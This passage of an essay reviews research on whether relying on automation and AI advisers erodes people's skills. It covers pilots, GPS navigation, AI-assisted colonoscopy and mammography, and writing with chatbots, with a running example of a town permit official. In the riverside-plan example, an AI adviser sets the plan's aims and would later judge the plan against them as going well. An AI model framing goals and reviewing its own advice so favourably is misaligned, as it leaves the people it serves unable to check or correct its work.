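The flight director is a closer comparison. Eleven of the sixteen pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on to keep their skills sharp. The researchers thought this probably wasn't enough to maintain their instrument-scanning skills, because the flight director had already calculated what to do. An official who writes every decision herself but starts from the adviser's recommendation may get similarly limited practice.

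The finding about career experience is harder to apply. The tests where recent practice helped were mostly of aircraft handling, and an official who has decided permits for twenty years may retain her knowledge of the town much longer than a pilot retains a feel for the controls. Casner and colleagues also warn that their results depend on pilots having first mastered manual flying. Her senior colleagues may have mastered their own work in that way, but the recruit, who has never decided a file alone, has not.

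Pilots also get regular tests and quick feedback, which the official lacks. The pilots whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested went through four simulator events a year and had fixed limits to fly within. A pilot who drifts off the approach path can see it on the display within seconds. The official has no licence check, and two competent officials may disagree about whether an extra storey suits its street. If she approves the wrong workshop, she may not find out for a year, if ever. Pilots' skills decline despite the tests and feedback, so skills in a job without them could decline further.

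Many of the accidents' lessons about surprise don't apply to her, though, because the Air France crew lost control in less than a minute and she usually has days.

The bigger difference may be how the tools fail. An autopilot that disconnects sets off an alarm, but an AI adviser can give bad advice in the same tone as good advice. Its failures are closer to the tests in which Casner and colleagues silenced the alerts, though even there a pilot with a faulty altimeter could check another one across the cockpit. The official can make a comparable check only by reading the file herself.

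## What does relying on satellite navigation do to people's sense of direction?

The pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested could still work their equipment without the flight computer, but several lost track of where they were. Satellite navigation takes over the same kind of tracking for drivers and walkers. A Global Positioning System (GPS) device finds its user's position, plans a route and gives an instruction at each turn. Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a safe tool, works this way, so it matters what its users lose and whether the loss makes them less safe.

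### Following turns and knowing the way

Suppose the permit official drives across town to inspect a site. She can get there by turning left at the church and right at the bridge, without knowing that the bridge is north of the church or that the school lies between them. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, call this a stimulus-response strategy, in which a person learns a movement for each cue. With a spatial memory strategy, she instead learns where landmarks lie relative to one another and builds a mental map.

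Learning a route as a series of turns depends on the caudate nucleus, which also supports habits such as riding a bicycle, while building a mental map of the area depends on the hippocampus, which also supports memory for events. People with damage to the hippocampal system have trouble building mental maps but can still learn the turns and follow a route.

The difference matters when, for example, the council closes the bridge. A driver with a mental map can work out another route, but a driver who knows only the turns is stuck. Dahmani and Bohbot built a virtual maze around this idea. Twelve paths lead out from a central platform, with landmarks such as pyramids and mountains in the distance. The player sees the paths two at a time, and one path in each pair leads to an object. A player can learn to go left on seeing the pyramids, or can learn that the correct path lies slightly to the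 right of them. The researchers then pair the paths differently. The objects stay where they were, but a path that was on the left may now be on the right, so a player who learned only the turn takes the wrong path.

A GPS instruction such as "turn right in 500 metres" is much like one of these learned turns. The driver doesn't even have to remember it, because the device will repeat it on the next trip.

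### What people learn with a device in hand

*Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes a study in which Toru Ishikawa and colleagues asked 66 people to find six places in a city on foot. Each route was 157 to 325 yards long and had three turns. Twenty-two people used a mobile phone with GPS, 23 used a paper map, and 21 walked each route once with a researcher before finding the way alone.

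The GPS users stopped more often, walked further and moved more slowly than the map users. They also drew poorer sketch maps of the routes afterwards. The people who had walked the route with a researcher arrived fastest, made the fewest stops and pointed back to where they had started more accurately than the GPS users did.

The phones of the time may explain some of this. Ishikawa and colleagues thought that their walkers were unfamiliar with the device and that its screen was often too small to show both the walker and the destination. They also thought GPS encouraged people to look down at the screen instead of around them, a problem that better phones would not necessarily fix. In *Online mobile map effect*, Sugimoto, Kusumi and colleagues (2021) still found that people learned a route less well with a smartphone map than with a paper one.

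Another likely cause is that the device makes the decisions. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding* compared tools that required different amounts of planning. People whose tool displayed a route simply followed it, and they remembered the scenes along the way less well than people whose paper map showed no route.

Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, looked for this difference in the brain. They trained 24 people on the streets of Soho, in London, and the next day scanned their brains while they watched ten films of journeys through the area. In five films, the viewers had to choose the shortest way to a destination at each junction, and they chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time. In the other five, the researchers told them which button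 to press.

When the viewers were choosing, activity in the right posterior hippocampus rose and fell with the change in the number of connecting streets each time they entered a new street. The researchers found no significant relationship when the viewers were following instructions. The activity probably came from memory, because people who had never trained in Soho could not reliably judge these changes from the films.

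The viewers had the same knowledge of Soho in both kinds of film, but they seem to have used it only when they had to choose which way to go. This supports the premise that assistance removes practice. But the study compared tasks on a single day, so it does not show that the hippocampus or anyone's sense of direction gets worse as a result.

### Are regular users worse without it?

If the official uses GPS to reach a site, she may be unable to find it again on her own but still able to learn her way around a new town without it. To study this wider ability, researchers have to compare people with different GPS habits and test them without the device.

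Dahmani and Bohbot studied fifty Montreal drivers aged 19 to 35, all of whom drove at least four days a week. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed interviews. Drivers with more GPS hours tended to notice fewer landmarks in a virtual maze ($r = -0.26$) and draw poorer maps of it ($r = -0.22$), but GPS hours accounted for only about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in those scores. Drivers with more hours took no longer to learn the mazes.

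The most recent meta-analysis is Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, which reviews 23 studies and pools data from 18. It separates three things that people often treat as one:

| Outcome | Pooled correlation with GPS use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
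| Finding the way | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

The measured effect of GPS use on finding the way is close to zero, but it comes mostly from people who still had the device. In six of the eight experiments of that kind, GPS users did better than people with other aids or none. Miola and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how well people find their way unaided once the device is gone.

The evidence on knowledge of the environment is also less consistent than the pooled figure suggests. All five studies that correlated GPS use with this knowledge found a negative relationship. Of the six experiments, though, two found that GPS users learned less, two found that they did better and two found no difference. The favourable results are weak, because one experiment let people keep the GPS during the test and the other found an advantage on only one measure. But Miola and colleagues judged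 that more than two thirds of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

A larger study, which the review does not include, found no significant relationship overall. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, tested more than 800 people in the United States with *Sea Hero Quest*, a mobile game in which players study a map and then steer a boat to a series of checkpoints from memory. Scores in the game predict how well people find their way in real cities. The researchers measured reliance on GPS with nearly the same questionnaire as Dahmani and Bohbot, and found that people who relied on GPS more did not take significantly longer routes. They calculated that a sample of that size had a 98 per cent chance of detecting an effect that explained about 3 per cent of the variation, which is roughly the size of the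 pooled correlation for knowledge of the environment. They also report a small difference between women and men in how reliance on GPS related to performance, but their paper describes it as statistically significant in one place and not significant in another.

The two tests may measure different abilities. Dahmani and Bohbot's mazes had many landmarks, while Yavuz and colleagues' game levels had very few, so GPS could make people notice landmarks less without affecting how well they remember a map. Still, a study this large found no clear overall effect, which is evidence against the claim that GPS use ruins people's sense of direction in general.

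### Do poor navigators use GPS more, or does it make them worse?

A correlation between GPS use and a poor sense of direction, measured at a single point in time, can't show that GPS use causes the problem. People who get lost easily have good reason to buy a GPS device, and they would score badly on tests of navigation even if using it did them no harm.

Dahmani and Bohbot tried to answer the question by inviting their fifty drivers back. They had not planned a follow-up, and many drivers had moved away or were hard to reach, so only 13 returned, about three years after the first test. The table compares the original results with the changes in these 13 people. A negative number means that more hours of GPS use went with a worse score or a worse change in score.

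| Measure | 50 drivers: lifetime hours and score | 13 drivers: hours since first test and change in score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Map drawing | −0.22 | −0.52 (−0.79 to −0.21) |
| Landmarks used | −0.21 | −0.32 (−0.68 to −0.05) |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 | −0.57 (−0.95 to 0.61) |
| Rearranged maze, first try | −0.22 | 0.05 (−0.60 to 0.60) |
| Rearranged maze, second try | −0.08 | −0.68 (−0.91 to −0.10) |

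In the follow-up, the researchers adjusted for each driver's starting score and earlier GPS use. The result is therefore not just that people who were already poor navigators went on using GPS more, which is the simplest version of the reverse explanation.

But a driver whose abilities were slipping for some other reason might have turned to GPS during those three years. A driver who took a job with the same commute every day might have explored less and also changed how much they used GPS. The correlations would also look the same if the heavy users had improved on their second visit, but less than the light users. And the results are not very consistent. Performance on the first try at the rearranged maze was related to GPS use among the fifty drivers but not among the 13, and the reverse was true for the second try. With 13 people, one or two unusual drivers could produce much of this.

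Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use probably caused the decline, because people who used it more did not rate their own sense of direction lower. This is weak evidence, because the ratings mostly did not reflect ability in this study. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, drivers who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the second try after the paths changed. For the 13 who returned, the correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating had an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, so it could be almost any value. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against drawing strong conclusions from such a small group.

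Other studies suggest that confidence affects who uses GPS. Across the studies that Miola and colleagues pooled, people who used it more rated their sense of direction lower. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found the same among healthy older adults, but those who used GPS more did no worse when tested. They may use it because they doubt their sense of direction, whatever their actual ability. They had also probably developed that ability before GPS was common, just as the senior staff in the permit office had learned their work before the adviser arrived. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who have always had GPS.

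Ideally, researchers would assign people at random to use GPS or not for a few years and then test them all without it. The closest study in the meta-analysis is from 2018, when Fajnerová and colleagues had people use GPS in augmented-reality glasses for about three hours a week. After three months they were no worse at finding their way or judging directions than people without the glasses. Three months may be too short, and Miola and colleagues rated the study as having a high risk of bias. Miola and colleagues think the cause probably runs both ways, with weaker navigators relying on GPS more and so getting even less practice. That seems plausible, but so far there is better evidence that people learn less about a route while following instructions than that they lose the ability to learn routes.

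### Losing the route but keeping the destination

Suppose, though, that the pessimists are right and years of Google Maps have left a driver unable to find her way across her own town. She has lost control of the means, because she can't reach her goal without the tool, but she still controls the ends. She decided to go to the railway station before she opened the app, and she will notice if it takes her somewhere else. Its mistakes may delay her by an hour, but they are unlikely to leave her pursuing the wrong goal for years without knowing it.

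Karnofsky stressed that a Google Maps user can ignore the suggested route, but a driver who doesn't know the roads has little basis for ignoring it. She is still fairly safe, largely because she chose the destination herself and can check that she has reached it.

Even in navigation, the protections can fail. Dahmani and Bohbot describe travel among the Inuit of northern Canada, who traditionally find their way by the wind, the patterns of snowdrifts and the stars. The most direct GPS route there is rarely the best one, because the device calculates it without considering whether it is safe. Travellers who know the land can recognise an unsafe route before setting out. Without that knowledge, they may not notice the danger until they are already on thin ice.

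In many requests for advice, people are protected by setting the goal themselves, by being able to check the result, or by both. The official who asks how to cut the town hall's heating bill has set the goal, and she can check next winter's bill to see whether the advice worked. A visitor who asks an app how to spend an afternoon lets it influence the goal, but knows by evening whether the afternoon was enjoyable.

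Suppose the council asks the official for a twenty-year plan for the riverside. She wants the area to be "better" but hasn't decided what that means, so she asks the adviser. It suggests three aims (fewer flooded homes, more visitors and lower costs) and ranks the options against them. All three are sensible, and she adopts them. Nobody has mentioned the boatyard families who can't afford to stay if more visitors come. She is still free to choose any option on the list, but the aims it suggested have already shaped much of the town's future.

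She won't easily find out later whether it was the right place to go. Ten years on, the cafés are full, the boatyard has closed and the river has not flooded. That might be because of the plan, or because the winters were dry, and she can't see how the town would have turned out if it had chosen differently. If she asks the adviser to review the plan, it will probably measure the results against the aims it originally suggested and report that the plan is going well.

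Advice on policy or strategy loses both protections when the person's goal is vague and the advice fills it in, and when the results are slow, have many causes and can't be compared with an alternative. Some policies are easier to check, such as a change to the timing of traffic lights, where a council can measure the queues within a week. Human consultants can also shape a client's goals, but an official who uses one adviser for every plan has fewer chances to hear a different view of what the town's goals should be.

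The official also needs knowledge that the driver can do without. A driver can forget the roads because she can check whether she has reached her destination. If the official can't check the result, her main remaining protection is to examine the reasoning before she acts, which requires knowing the riverside well enough to notice that the boatyard is missing from the plan.

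## Do experts who use AI decision aids keep their own judgment?

The official may never learn whether her riverside plan was a mistake. Doctors often get clearer feedback, because a laboratory can examine the growth they removed and a later cancer can reveal one they missed. Medicine is therefore a good field for studying how working with an AI decision aid affects experts.

Researchers have studied three problems, each of which needs separate evidence. First, the official in the permit office might do worse with the AI adviser off than she did before she had it. Second, she might follow the adviser when it is wrong. Third, even if her own judgment is as good as ever, she might not improve on the adviser's recommendations, so the town would do just as well to issue them without her review.

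### Fewer adenomas on the days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill at this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

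Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the detector came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it.

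The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. The researchers compared the doctors' unaided examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the AI with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

| Period | Examinations | Found an adenoma | Detection rate |
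|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, and found eight cancers in the second period compared with six in the first. There were too few of these cases to show that the decline was harmless.

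The last row of the table shows that even with the detector running, the doctors found adenomas no more often than they had before they got it. Randomised trials usually find that AI raises the rate, by about 8 percentage points in a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite. The doctors may have got worse, and the AI may have made up for part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and suggest that some trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because exposure to it has already weakened the doctors in the comparison group. Alternatively, the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas.

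### Patients, workload or effort?

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This let the four centres take more patients from their waiting lists for diagnostic examinations, and the number of these examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

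In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra work could explain the result, since busier doctors have less time and get more tired. But the count covers only diagnostic examinations, and the doctors had stopped doing screening ones for much of the second period, so their total workload probably rose by less than the count did.

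The change in patients seems a more serious problem. People from a waiting list may differ from those the centres would otherwise have seen. The later patients had a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that some of the difference between the groups probably remained after the adjustment. She also notes that it is unclear from the paper whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

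The doctors might also have tried less hard without AI. They knew whether the detector was on, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the tube. A doctor who hurried on the days without AI would find fewer adenomas without losing any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such tools become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work alone, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy images when AI was marking the growths.

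Three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to lose a skill, as Osmani also pointed out. The Polish doctors were still doing nearly half of their diagnostic examinations without AI, whereas people in the skill-decay experiments that Arthur and colleagues pooled had stopped doing the task altogether. So if the AI did cause the decline, a change in attention or habit is a more likely explanation than forgetting.

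The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and the 14 male doctors' from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more examinations, about 26 of them the women's. Something that affected only a few doctors could therefore account for much of the result. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they started highest, perhaps partly because unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues warn that they had too few examinations per doctor to measure individual changes reliably.

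Others accept the decline but doubt that it is a problem. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool does a task reliably, doctors practise it less and focus on others, such as checking that they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation", and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. They write that the Polish study shows this already happening. That claim seems too strong, because the researchers did not test whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

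Three of the study's authors, replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. Gan and Gan use the study to motivate their own model, but they also say the study can't separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the patients.

### No decline in Norway or Japan

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before they had an AI polyp detector, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 examinations in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory result.

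| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the removal were 0.93 times their original odds (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval is consistent with a modest decline but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, though the two studies measured different things.

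Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If they are right, the effect fades once doctors stop using AI. The doctors might have got into the habit of looking less carefully, or lost a little skill that they soon regained through practice. Comparing the first few examinations after the AI was removed with later ones might help show which happened.

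However, the Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it, which would make them unlikely to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors would normally have improved over the roughly two years of the trial, so their unchanged performance could be a sign of slower learning. The trial had no comparison group of trainees working without AI, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

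A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered three years and more than 4,700 examinations. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial on the study, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system.

A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that, in the same data, doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often when they worked without AI. The rate for invasive cancers was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have had more cancers to find, even though the researchers had matched the groups.

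The September 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems right. The Polish study is a reason to test for a decline in unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that AI causes one.

None of these studies covers a whole career. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The accountants may be a better guide than the doctors to what happens when a tool does a task completely, since the doctors kept examining patients throughout.

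Lenharo cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried that over-reliance on AI would lead to a loss of skills. The survey didn't measure how many had actually lost skills, but it suggests that the risk is well known among the people who would have to guard against it.

### Following advice that is wrong

Deference is easier to study than lost skill, because a researcher can give a doctor a wrong answer and see whether the doctor follows it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Sánchez reviews the results in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

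A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, looked at false alarms. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had mistaken harmless features for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. The table shows how often readers in each study gave the right rating.

| Experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Harmless scans, no AI | Harmless scans, false alarm |
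|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography figures compare radiologists' accuracy when the advice was wrong with their accuracy when it was right, so part of the gap comes from the help that right advice gave. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. Even so, the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The scan study's comparison with no AI is more useful, but each of its percentages is based on only 30 readings.

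Experience helped in both studies, and in the second it seems to have protected readers fully. If experience lets doctors resist bad advice, trainees who gain less of it because they work with AI may stay easier to mislead. Neither study tested this, because the researchers compared people at different career stages and did not follow anyone over time.

An AI tool can also mislead experts by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammogram cases, including cancers that the AI had missed. The readers caught a median of 71 per cent of those cancers without AI and 39 per cent with it. The researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

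Some doctors follow wrong advice even when they have read the evidence correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee doctors classified mammograms and then decided how to manage each patient. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they had classified correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. Similarly, an official might notice a missing fire exit but approve the building because an AI adviser had rated it low risk, and a test of her ability to read plans would not reveal this problem.

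Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not stop experts from following its bad advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped a little. The same wrong advice did about as much damage when researchers told physicians that it came from a human expert as when they said it came from an AI system.

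People may not notice that they have been misled. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than they were with no explanation, and the students' confidence stopped tracking whether they were right. It also cites other work in which people who relied more on AI got worse at detecting its errors but stayed just as confident. AI is not the only cause of overconfidence, though. Among 157 first-year medical students working on simulated patients, at least 95 per cent overestimated how well they had done.

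### What does the person add?

Let $H$ be how well a person does alone, $A$ how well the AI does alone, and $T$ how well they do together. The aid helps the person if $T > H$. The person improves on the aid if $T > A$. Together they beat the better of the two only if

$$T > \max(H, A)$$

Many trials compare only experts using AI ($T$) with experts working without it ($H$). Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues that also tested the AI alone. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half with access to GPT-4, now an old model, and half with only their usual resources. Expert raters scored their reasoning. The median score was 74 per cent without the model and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

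These physicians can't have been deferring too much, since they would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test these explanations. The cases were also written summaries, in which someone had already gathered and selected the relevant facts. Doctors have to do that themselves with real patients, and the trial doesn't show that GPT-4 could.

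The permit office shows why improving on a good adviser is hard. In the earlier example, the official never overturned a correct recommendation. If she wrongly overturns a share $o$ of them and catches a share $c$ of the errors, then

$$T = A + c(1-A) - oA$$

and she improves on the adviser only if $c(1-A) > oA$. If the adviser is right on 920 files out of 1,000 and she wrongly overturns 5 per cent of those, she introduces 46 errors. She must then catch more than 46 of its 80 mistakes, or 57.5 per cent, to do any good. If a better adviser is right on 980 files, the same habit introduces 49 errors, and there are only 20 mistakes to catch. She would make the results worse even if she caught every one. As the adviser improves, she has to become much more selective about when she intervenes, and she gets fewer real errors to learn from.

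AI has improved experts' results in some kinds of work. The largest trial that Sánchez reviews randomised nearly 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either in the standard way, by two radiologists, or with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the radiologists do not seem to have missed more cancers by spending less time reading. But no group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added.

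Experts may gain little from an AI aid, even in detection tasks. One randomised colonoscopy trial with 685 patients found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. But *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026), another randomised trial, found no benefit among highly experienced doctors who already detected more adenomas than the researchers had expected.

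Sánchez thinks the difference between detection and diagnosis may lie in how hard the advice is to check. A detector points to a spot on the screen, which the doctor can quickly look at again. When a chatbot proposes a diagnosis in fluent prose, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the permit office well. The official can measure a doorway on the plan if the adviser marks it as too narrow, but if the adviser reports that a building suits its street, she has to work through the whole question again or accept the advice unchecked.

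## What happens to understanding and opinion when people write with AI?

When the permit official refuses an application, she has to write down her reasons, and drafting them helps her decide. She may think at first that a workshop is wrong for its street, find that she can't say why, and approve it. If the adviser drafts the letter, she gets fluent reasons without having to work them out herself.

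Many people now write with AI at work. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which writing accounted for 40 per cent of work-related messages. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked the chatbot to change existing text rather than write something new.

Writing with an AI assistant could affect how well people understand a subject, how well they later write without help, and what they come to believe. Each effect needs its own test, because someone can write an excellent defence of a view that the assistant supplied.

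### The "cognitive debt" study

The best-known experiment is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), in which 54 people wrote essays in three sessions. Eighteen used a chatbot, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and used the recordings to estimate how strongly activity in different parts of the brain was connected.

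Brain connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in chatbot users, who also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which former chatbot users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used the chatbot. The former chatbot users showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as a sign of lower engagement. They use the term "cognitive debt" in the paper's subtitle, and The Decoder covered the study under the headline *ChatGPT might be draining your brain, MIT warns*.

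Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, think the results support much weaker conclusions. They calculate that the study needed about 159 people for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That standard is strict, and many researchers accept 80 per cent, but the final session had only 18 people in two groups. Nobody in that session kept their old tool while returning to a familiar topic, so it is hard to separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of writing about the same topic again.

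They have several objections to the brain measurements. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses and did not explain clearly how they guarded against chance findings. The researchers also counted a connection as "significant" when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. Even a real drop in connectivity could come from a change of strategy or lower motivation.

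The finding about quotation is better supported, at least for the first three sessions. Chatbot users were significantly worse at quoting their essays than people who used a search engine or no tool at all. But search engine users did no worse than people who used no tool, which fits poorly with the idea that the debt grows with the amount of outside help. The paper contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the final session.

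Reciting a sentence is also a poor test of understanding. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about the arguments in their essays, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers, as Stanković and colleagues point out.

The remaining findings are that people who write with a chatbot remember less of the wording and feel less like the author, which is unsurprising because they wrote less of the text. As Lira and colleagues note, the study didn't test unaided writing skill, so it can't show that anyone became a worse writer or thinker. The memory problem could still matter in the permit office, where the official may have to look up her own reasons if an applicant phones to ask why she refused his extension.

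### Thinner advice and less persistence

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, tested understanding more directly, in seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants learned about a topic from a chatbot or an ordinary web search, then wrote advice about it. Melumad and Yun expected chatbot users to learn less deeply because a finished summary spares people the work of finding and combining sources.

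The results fitted this. Melumad, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, reports that the chatbot users put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. In one experiment, summarised in infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 readers who didn't know where the advice came from found the chatbot users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. The pattern appeared even when the chatbot and web search gave the same core facts, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

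The chatbot users also felt that they had learned less, which suggests that people sometimes notice what they lose by using a tool. But it is hard to tell from their advice whether they knew less or just didn't bother to write much. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that their pay did not depend on the quality of the advice. An official who may have to defend her letter at an appeal has more reason to write it carefully.

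Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured giving up separately from answering incorrectly. In three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, they randomly assigned 1,222 people to work with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

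The table shows how people did on those last three problems. The effect size $d$ is the gap between the groups in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Solved, never had AI | Solved, after AI | $d$ | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 74% | 57% | −0.45 | 11% | 20% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, repeated (585) | 77% | 71% | −0.20 | 7% | 10% | 0.10 |
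| Reading (168) | 89% | 76% | −0.42 | 1% | 8% | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand with a test taken without AI. The gap in solving was then less than half as large, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

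How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who said they had not used it solved 89 per cent, well above the group without AI, even though neither group had any help. The groups therefore probably differed in ways that three easy screening problems did not detect.

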